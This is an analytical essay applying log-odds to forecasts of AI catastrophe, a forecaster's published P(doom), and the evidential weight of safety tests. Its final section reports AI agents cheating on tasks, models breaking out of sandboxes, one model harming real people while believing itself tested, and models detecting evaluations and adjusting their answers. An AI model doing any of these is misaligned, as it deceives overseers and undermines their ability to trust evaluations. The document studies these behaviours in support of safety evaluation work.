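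Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

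The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | −5 | −0.42 |
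| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 | +0.26 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts fell from 8.4 bits to 7.7. Almost all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, but in bits that group moved only 1.6 times as far as the sceptics. Even this modest convergence depends on which average is used. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, and the gap between the two groups' means narrowed by only about 0.1 bits.

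Discussion accounted for only some of the changes. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and a sixth raised a forecast only to correct a typo.

The 4.7-bit difference between the tournament's 3.0 bits and the final 7.7 doesn't measure how far the two camps moved apart, because the institute chose the 22 people for their disagreement. The event they forecast also included a collapse that left many more than 5,000 survivors.

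Forecasts also varied widely within the groups. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from one in a million to 2%, a spread of 14 bits, nearly twice the gap between the two group medians. The most worried sceptic, at 2%, was only 0.3 bits below the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%.

The participants also forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than the ones about existential catastrophe. The gap is smaller in log-odds, at 5.5 bits instead of 7.7, but larger in percentage points, at 31 instead of about 20. Sceptics who think it would be very hard to kill the last survivors naturally give more weight to a disaster that leaves many people alive, but they still disagree with the concerned group about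 how likely such a disaster is.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The medians were 40% and 30%, a gap of 0.6 bits. Many sceptics apparently expected serious trouble, but much later. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

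One participant in the sceptical group thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The two probabilities are 5.0 bits apart in log-odds. If the threshold for drastic action is 0.5%, this difference doesn't affect the decision because both probabilities are above the threshold. An increase from 0.4% to 0.8% is only about one bit, but it changes the decision because it crosses the threshold.

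### Questions that might change their minds

The institute and the participants proposed about 250 questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change people's estimates. They collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

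Other questions mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, would have changed few minds.

The sceptics could not have expected their forecasts to change much, whatever questions they were asked. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can give herself at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because her current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later, and 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would move a person at probability p by only 2p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.2 percentage points for someone at 0.1% and 37.5 for someone at 25%.

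A measure based on percentage points therefore makes sceptics look almost immovable. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with two examples, each with a 20% chance of a yes:

| Participant | Before | After a yes | After a no | Average move in percentage points | Average move in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

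The concerned participant expects their estimate to move eight times as far as the sceptic's in percentage points, but the sceptic expects to move almost twice as far in bits. Bits are the more useful measure for someone looking for evidence that would change the sceptic's view of the world. A funder whose grants depend on the probability of catastrophe would learn more from the concerned participant's question, because its answer could change that probability by almost 19 percentage points.

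### The 2026 panel

The institute now also runs a three-year survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the wave of May and June 2026. It asked about AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

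| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 3.7 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.4 |

The institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. For 2100, the difference between the scenarios is nearly as large as the difference between experts and superforecasters in 2022 forecasts of the same event.

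Even the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming anything about progress. The two panels consist of different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The two scenarios are also hard to combine into one overall forecast, because that requires a probability for each. An earlier wave included a question about the scenarios, but critics noticed that it had asked people to predict a later judgement by others. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

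In the 2026 wave, experts, superforecasters and the public estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. In log-odds, the superforecasters' median was half a bit above the experts', and the experts' was 1.6 bits above the public's. Assuming the event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the medians for 2050 gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and 18% and 35% for superforecasters.

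Fifty deaths and the end of humanity are very different events, so superforecasters have not become more worried than experts about extinction. The word "catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a separate panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that such outcomes could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, if nobody acts to reduce the risk.

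If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% or more. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 10%. The institute's estimate for a similar financial loss is 16% by 2031, which is close to the 10% figure but far below 85%. Measuring the gap between the two panels therefore requires knowing how the 18 risks are related.

### Asking for "1 in X"

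The format of a probability question can affect the answer far more than the choice of respondents. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as a coin toss (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000). Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million.

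That is a drop of 19 bits, or a factor of about 600,000, and is more than six times the gap between experts and superforecasters on the same event. Nobody's view of AI had changed that much. Most of the graduates probably thought extinction was very unlikely but had no particular number in mind, so they picked one that sounded right in the format they were given.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. A commenter on the tournament announcement suspected that the examples had most of the effect, and proposed giving people rare examples as percentages and common ones, such as the roll of a die, as "1 in X". Another commenter thought the format would matter even with few examples, because people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and other long shots.

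Research on how people read risks somewhat supports the second explanation. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". Someone expressing a faint worry might therefore choose a smaller probability when writing it as "1 in X" than as a percentage. However, this research compared reactions to numbers that people were shown, and gives no reason to expect an effect as large as 19 bits.

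An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had views already, and superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a tenth as large would still be 1.9 bits, nearly two thirds of the gap between the two groups.

### What accuracy scores can settle

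By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

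The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecasts by 3.7:1, or 1.9 bits. Multiplying the ratios for all four results as if they were independent gives about 65:1, or 6 bits. This overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

The superforecasters' caution helped them on green technology, where both groups expected too much but the experts expected more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the scores are of very little help in deciding whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

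More questions of the same kind would help only slowly, because of how scores behave near 0%. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. Suppose that events of some kind happen 1% of the time. Ada says 1% and Ben says 0.1%. Each time the event happens, Ada gains ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303 nats, on Ben. Each time it doesn't, she loses ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905 nats. Her average gain per question is

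0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.014 nats

Ada needs about 213 independent questions for the expected evidence in her favour to reach 3.0 nats, or 20:1. There is a 12% chance that none of the 213 events happens, in which case the scores would favour Ben by about 7:1, even though he is wrong. Two events would favour Ada by 15:1. She passes 20:1 only if at least three happen, and the chance of that is about 36%.

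The same disagreement would be easy to settle near the middle of the scale. If Ada forecast 50%, Ben forecast 9% (again 3.3 bits lower), and the true rate were 50%, about six questions would be enough to expect 20:1 evidence against Ben. If Ben were right about the rare events and they happened only 0.1% of the time, he would need about 445 questions to expect 20:1 evidence against Ada.

Human extinction is a single question, and avoiding it would provide little evidence about which group was right. If 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe from AI, that will favour the sceptics' 0.12% over the concerned group's 20% by a factor of 0.9988/0.8 = 1.25, or 0.3 bits. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then give the sceptics a 56% chance of being right. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167:1.

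## One forecaster's published estimate, recalculated

In June 2025 Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, posted *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). He published every step from his arguments to his estimate, whereas panel medians don't show how any one forecaster reached a number. He combined his probabilities for a list of claims into a 30.63% chance of doom, then cut it to 2.76% using three numbers he called Bayes factors. He raised the result to 3.38% later that month and to 17.42% in August 2026.

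### From a list of claims to 30.63%

The list comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. It has 11 claims, and Shapira thinks that anyone who rejects them all should expect doom. Robins merged two of them and gave no probability to another, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning. He gave the rest these chances of being true:

| Claim | First version, 2025 | Revised version, 2025 | 2026 |
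|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| People can solve the alignment of superintelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| People would stop a misaligned AI in time | 20% | 20% | 30% |
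| A misaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Once alignment is solved, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of doom before any adjustment | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |

A hostile takeover happens only if the first eight claims are all false. In the first version, the probability of that is 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99, or 18.47%. Robins thinks 20% of futures with harmless or aligned AI would still go badly, which adds the other 12.16 points.

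In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a July 2025 debate with Robins, Shapira warned that the claims aren't independent enough to multiply their probabilities rigorously. By then, Anthropic's research on misaligned AI agents had persuaded Robins to lower his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%, which raised his first-stage estimate to 37.5%.

### Redoing the update

Robins thought the 30.63% estimate didn't account for three reassuring facts, so he multiplied it by a factor for each. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought humanity would probably be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and top government officials apparently thought so too. The result was 2.76%.

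Robins should have multiplied the odds instead. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of 0.442, and multiplying by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.09 gives odds of 0.0397, or a probability of 3.8%. In bits, the factors are −0.4, −2.3 and −0.7, which total −3.47 before rounding, so he starts at −1.18 bits and should end at −4.65. If he starts from 37.5%, or −0.74 bits, he should end at −4.21 bits, or 5.1%, rather than the 3.38% he reported.

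The shortcut works only when the starting probability is small:

| Starting probability | Probability × 0.09 | Odds × 0.09, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.90% | 0.99% |
| 30.63% | 2.76% | 3.8% |
| 37.5% | 3.38% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 45% |
| 99% | 8.9% | 90% |

The mistake is obvious with factors above 1. If Robins had found evidence of doom with a factor of 4, the shortcut would have raised the probability of doom from 30.63% to 123%, when the right answer is 64%. Factors below 1 never give an impossible probability of doom, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. But the shortcut gives inconsistent results if we also apply it to survival. A factor of 0.75 for doom is a factor of 1/0.75 for survival, so doom would fall to 23.0% while survival rose from 69.4% to 92.5%, for a total of more than 115%.

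A commenter, Jason, noticed that Robins's factors allowed only answers between 0% and 9%, whatever he thought of the claims. The 9% ceiling comes from the shortcut. Applying the same factors to the odds instead lowers a starting 99% chance of doom to 90%.

The error is small compared with Robins's own uncertainty. It is 0.5 bits in the first version and 0.6 in the revised one, while the 95% range he gave Shapira ran from one in a thousand to 80% or 90%, which spans at least 12 bits. The error could still matter to someone with a fixed threshold, such as the Future Fund's 3%, which lies between 2.76% and 3.8%.

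In the debate, Shapira explained that Bayes factors multiply odds, and Robins agreed. Robins then softened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 and announced a new P(doom) of 8%, which again comes from multiplying the probability. Multiplying the odds instead gives 11.9%. Shapira was right that going from 3% to 8% is a bigger change than it sounds, but overstated it by comparing it to going from 50% to more than 90%. The change is 1.5 bits, which would take 50% to about 74%.

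### Can an opinion have a Bayes factor?

Robins's 0.2 means that superforecasters would be five times as likely to be this unworried in a safe world as in a doomed one. He picked the number to express his view that if he and the superforecasters disagreed, the mistake was probably his. He didn't estimate how likely they would be to be this unworried in either world.

Deferring to someone is different from multiplying by a fixed factor. The superforecasters' figure, from the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study in 2023, was 0.12%. Someone who trusted them completely would adopt that figure whatever she had believed before. Starting from 30.63%, she would have to multiply her odds by about 1/370 (−8.5 bits), but starting from 0.05% she would have to raise them. Robins's factor would instead lower 0.05% to 0.01%, further from the superforecasters' figure. That could be right if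 the superforecasters had separate evidence of safety that she hadn't seen, but Robins's argument was about their skill.

Robins defended the practice to Shapira with the example of someone who is 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. He said this person should drop below 10% after learning of the expert consensus. That is sensible, but it requires multiplying the person's odds by less than 1/890. A factor of 0.2 would leave them at 95%. Medical researchers can justify such a strong update with trial data on vaccines, but nobody has trial data on superintelligence.

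The 0.12% was also weaker evidence than Robins thought. He wrote that nearly all the superforecasters in the study turned out to be sceptics, but the institute had chosen the sceptics for their low estimates. The group would probably have reported a low figure whether or not doom was coming, as Jeroen Willems pointed out under the 2025 post. The superforecasters' 0.38% median from the 2022 tournament is a fairer guide, though still far below Robins's first-stage estimate. Shapira mentioned a much higher estimate, 32%, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and Robins said he would change his mind substantially if many superforecasters agreed with it.

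The historical factor is the weakest. Shapira asked what people would see before 2027 if humanity were going to die out that year, and if it weren't. Either way, they would see that humanity had never gone extinct, so the Bayes factor is 1. Robins conceded that his factor of 0.75 wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning, but he still wanted to count the historical record somewhere. One could count it when first judging the arguments for doom, since a long record of false alarms is a reason to check new alarms carefully.

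Robins justified the third factor with a Bayesian argument that developers are more likely to believe their work is safe if it really is. But he had observed only that they kept building AI and said little about the danger, which is not the same as believing it is safe. By 2026 he had thought of other explanations: they might consider the risk worth taking, feel trapped in a race, or not mind AI replacing humanity. A commenter who works in government advised him to drop the factor because top officials know much less about emerging risks than he supposed.

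Treating insiders' silence as evidence of safety implies that their warnings are evidence of danger. Suppose insiders would stay quiet with a probability of 80% in a safe world and 48% in a doomed one, which gives Robins's factor of 0.6. They would then speak up with probabilities of 20% and 52%, a factor of 2.6, or +1.4 bits. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace the technology because of the danger of losing control. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) cites the statement but only removes the old factor, thereby treating the warnings as no evidence. That is consistent if he now thinks insiders' behaviour is weak evidence about the risk, but not if he still believes his original argument.

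### Overlapping evidence and hindsight

Multiplying the three factors also assumes they are independent. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar predictions have come true, so they had probably already allowed for the failed prophecies. They could also see that AI companies weren't panicking. If their opinion already reflects both, only the factor of 0.2 should be applied. Then 30.63% falls to 8.1% instead of 3.8%, and 37.5% falls to 10.7%.

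Shapira also objected to the selection of factors. Anyone could think of more, including some that point towards doom, and Shapira gave Earth's history of mass extinctions as an example. Robins replied that mass extinctions provide little evidence about one particular danger in the next 20 years. That is a fair point, but it could also apply to failed prophecies about other dangers.

Jason suspected that Robins might have chosen different factors if the first stage had produced a different number. Robins had admitted in the post that he already believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, but promised that he hadn't set out to confirm it. He told Shapira that his intuition was 3% because he had been thinking in terms of factors like these all along.

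A little evidence supports him. When his first-stage estimate rose to 37.5%, he kept the same factors and let the answer rise. But the answer was still well within his original range, so he had no need to change the factors. To get from 30.63% to between 1% and 5%, he had to multiply the odds by a combined factor between 0.02 and 0.12. Someone choosing three round numbers by feel could easily land in that range without intending to.

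### A 60% weight instead

In the 2026 post Robins calls his use of Bayes factors "completely wrong". He drops the first and third, and gives superforecasters a 60% weight in an ordinary average. Their median was now 0.88% and his own first-stage estimate was 42.22%, so

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He describes this as a reduction from the 80% weight he gave superforecasters in 2025. At the time he gave them a factor of 0.2, but the two are equivalent, because multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with 0% and giving the 0% a weight of 80%. Although he called his method Bayesian, he was pooling probabilities linearly, and his three factors together gave a 91% weight to zero risk.

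Robins says he could also have adjusted his estimate logarithmically. With the same weights, averaging log-odds gives

0.6 × (−6.82) + 0.4 × (−0.45) = −4.27 bits

which is a probability of 4.9%. The next table applies each method to his estimates from both years, using the 2026 superforecaster median throughout:

| Method | From 37.5% | From 42.22% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × 0.09 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
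| Odds × 0.09 | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Log-odds average, 60% weight on superforecasters | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Linear average, 60% weight on superforecasters | 15.5% | 17.4% |

The year's news changes each row by less than two percentage points. It moved the first-stage estimate by only 0.3 bits, partly because some of it was good. Robins became more confident that powerful AI was coming and less hopeful that it would be moral, but a series of alarming but not catastrophic incidents made him think people were more likely to catch a rogue AI in time. Without that change, the 42.22% would have been 46.9%. Using a linear average instead of a logarithmic one moves the final answer by 2.0 bits, seven times as much as the news.

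The scale matters so much because the two forecasts are 6.4 bits apart. The linear average is 40% of Robins's estimate plus about half a percentage point from the superforecasters. If the superforecasters had said 0.088% instead of 0.88%, the linear average would have been only slightly lower, at 16.9%, but the log-odds average would have dropped from 4.9% to 1.3%.

Robins's reasoning is more like choosing between rival models than combining partial evidence, so linear pooling suits it. He would defer almost completely to superforecasters if he knew they were well calibrated, but he suspects that they neglect AI risk. If the 60% is his probability that they are right, and his own estimate is right otherwise, then 17.42% is the correct average.

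The weight should change with the forecasters' record. Robins cites the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Lowering their weight from 80% to 60% multiplies the odds that they are right by 0.375, so this one result would justify the whole reduction if his own model had put the chance of gold at about 6%. He doesn't say what chance his model would have produced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters did about as well as the experts over all 38 resolved questions, which is a reason not to lower their weight much for one miss. Robins calls the 60% largely arbitrary. At 80%, the linear average would be 9.1%.

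He may not need to settle on one estimate to decide which policies to support. He told Shapira that he would support largely similar measures whether the estimate was 1%, 5% or 15%, including public funding for safety research and stricter cybersecurity at AI companies.

### Averaging two different events

Even with the right averaging method, the two forecasts must be of the same event. The superforecasters' 0.88% is the chance that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Robins correctly calls this a weaker condition than extinction, but his own 42.22% also includes outcomes other than extinction. About 32.9 percentage points come from hostile AI takeovers that nobody stops. The other 9.3 come from futures that go badly without a hostile AI, which need not involve mass death. A permanent dictatorship, for example, might count toward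 Robins's figure but not the superforecasters'.

The first post had the same problem. Robins told readers that 2.76% was the chance that they and everybody they loved would be dead within 15 years, but two fifths of the 30.63% behind it came from futures without a hostile AI. Peter Wildeford, who took part in the 2023 study, commented that his own P(doom) was 20% to 30% while his probability of literal extinction was below 5%. Those figures are at least 2.2 bits apart, almost as much as Robins's entire adjustment for superforecasters. (The study also counted an unrecoverable collapse, as Willems pointed out, but another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, noted that an AI could seize power and still leave more than a million people alive.)

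If we count only the takeovers and assume that each would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the linear average falls from 17.4% to 13.7% and the log-odds average from 4.9% to 4.2%. This assumption probably overstates the deaths, because a takeover could leave most people alive.

The dates don't match either. Robins's list requires artificial general intelligence by 2040 but sets no deadline for the doom that follows. With the superforecasters' median of 2.4% for 2100, his linear average would have been 18.3% and his log-odds average 8.7%. Changing the date adds less than one percentage point to the linear average but nearly doubles the log-odds average, so using forecasts for the same period is especially important when pooling log-odds.

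## How far safety test results should move a belief about alignment

Robins treated the calm of forecasters and developers as evidence about doom. Safety tests provide more direct evidence, because they record what AI systems do. Some results from late 2026 look very good in log-odds, but they don't necessarily justify raising the log-odds of alignment by the same number of bits.

### Two large differences

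In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that fools the scoring system instead of doing the job properly, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The table gives the rates for five of the models, including the lowest and the highest:

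| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Log-odds in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | −6.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | −6.49 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | −3.52 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | −2.13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | +0.76 |

The lowest and highest rates are 7.7 bits apart. Even two models from the same company, Neon and Flash, are 4.3 bits apart.

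Anthropic tested two of its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5 went outside the limits in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is also a fall of 4.3 bits in log-odds.

Log-odds magnify sampling error when rates are low. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. If there were exactly 125, Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheat, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 4.4%. That interval spans 7.8 bits, as much as the gap between the best and worst models. The same number of runs would fix Flash's rate to within about one bit. (The real number is probably larger, since 62.8% of 125 is not a whole number, but runs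 of the same scenario are also less informative than runs of different ones.)

### From a behaviour rate to a belief

The log-odds of a rate describe how often a model does something in a particular test, while the log-odds of alignment describe how confident somebody is about what the model is trying to do. The Bayes factor of a test result is the probability that an aligned model would produce it, divided by the probability that a misaligned one would. The previous model's rate doesn't appear in this fraction. Anthropic's 4.3-bit fall would justify raising the log-odds of alignment by 4.3 bits only if an aligned model were about twenty times as likely as a misaligned one to produce the new result.

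Rates can also change a great deal when the model stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six leading models. When agents had an empty record of their teammates' work and knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. The difference is 5.0 bits, more than the difference between Anthropic's two models. The effect carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% for agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose earlier record had been empty.

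*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites a test in which one kind of misbehaviour fell from 52% in one OpenAI model to 0% in another. That is an infinite improvement in log-odds, but no finite number of clean runs should make anyone certain that a model is aligned.

Cheating is still relevant to alignment. Cawley (2026) gives the usual reason in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An experiment on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, supports this. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after the model was trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, the model's rate of cheating on other tasks rose from 28% to 78%, an increase of 3.2 bits in log-odds.

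Bad habits can spread from minor tasks to others, but a model that behaves well on minor tasks may still behave badly when more is at stake, since a model with dangerous goals might have no reason to cheat at programming exercises. Cheating also doesn't prove bad intentions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "cheating" in its own tests without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive.

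### An invented test

Suppose an aligned model has a 95% chance of a clean result on some test. (It isn't 100%, because an aligned model can make mistakes.) All the numbers in this example are invented. The next table shows what a clean result is worth, depending on how often a misaligned model would also get one:

| Chance of a clean result if misaligned | Bayes factor | Bits gained | A 20% belief in alignment becomes |
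|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +4.25 | 82.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | +0.93 | 32.2% |
| 90% | 1.06 | +0.08 | 20.9% |
| 99% | 0.96 | −0.06 | 19.3% |

The same clean result could provide over four bits of evidence for alignment or almost none. In the last row, it counts slightly against alignment, because a misaligned model that behaves perfectly under observation makes fewer slips than an honest one.

In this example, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. An aligned model fails 5% of the time. If a misaligned model fails 50% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds of alignment by 1/10, which changes the log-odds by −3.3 bits. If a misaligned model fails only 10% of the time, a failure still changes the log-odds by −1 bit, about thirteen times the size of the change from a pass.

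AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion after a security incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the test it was taking. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model thinks nothing around it is real. In their simulated replications, Mythos 5 also frequently took actions that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people.

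The table is about one model, whereas the estimates in the earlier cases were about whether humanity will align systems far more capable than any it has now. A test result on one model moves those estimates by far fewer bits than it moves a belief about the model itself. Suppose someone thinks a current model is 50% likely to be aligned. She gives humanity a 30% chance of aligning the more capable systems if the model is aligned and 15% if it isn't, or 22.5% overall. A clean test result worth 0.93 bits raises her belief that the model is aligned from 50% to 66%, but it raises her estimate for the more capable systems only from 22.5% to 24.8%, a gain of 0.19 bits.

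### Models that suspect a test

The 90% row is the most relevant to current models if they can tell when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's newer models can often recognise a test too, and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

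Suppose a misaligned model gets a clean result 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, its overall chance of a clean result is

0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 88.4%

and a clean result is worth 0.10 bits instead of 0.93.

But a model can consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea, or behave the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with access to the model's internal workings reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how much awareness of the test affected a real choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Replacing 96% with 43% in the calculation gives a misaligned model a 67.2% chance of a clean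 result, which makes the result worth 0.50 bits, about five times its value under the broader definition of test awareness.

Neither percentage measures how much better or worse the model behaves because of its suspicion. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. The direction isn't obvious, since a model that thinks everything is a simulation might behave worse than it would in real use. It would help to compare transcripts of the same tasks in which the model does and doesn't suspect a test. If it behaved similarly in both, the high rate of suspicion would matter much less.

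Anthropic and AISI disagree about why Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. In a short forum post (*mkatavic's shortform*), mkatavic argues that any fall in a measured rate of misbehaviour could mean better alignment or better concealment. mkatavic doubts that anyone can confidently credit better alignment when capability and test scores improve together, because more capable models should also be better at concealment.

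That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't make the results worthless. A high rate of misbehavior is informative even when a low rate isn't. If Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in 62.8% of runs, its developer has a problem to fix, even if the model suspects it is being tested. The sandbox result also rules out the possibility that Mythos 5.2 goes outside its limits as readily as Mythos 5 did under the same conditions.

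### Adding up similar tests

Many weak test results could together provide strong evidence. If each of ten clean results added 0.93 bits, the total would be 9.3 bits, enough to raise a 20% belief in alignment to over 99%.

This works only if each result is independent of the others once we know whether the model is aligned. Suppose instead that misaligned models come in two equally common types. Careful ones get a clean result 90% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, so the first clean result is worth the same 0.93 bits. But it also makes it likely that, if the model is misaligned, it is one of the careful ones, which would probably pass the next test too. For n clean results in a row, the Bayes factor is

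0.95ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Clean results in a row | Bits if simply added | Bits with two types | A 20% belief, simply added | A 20% belief, two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.14 | 47% | 35% |
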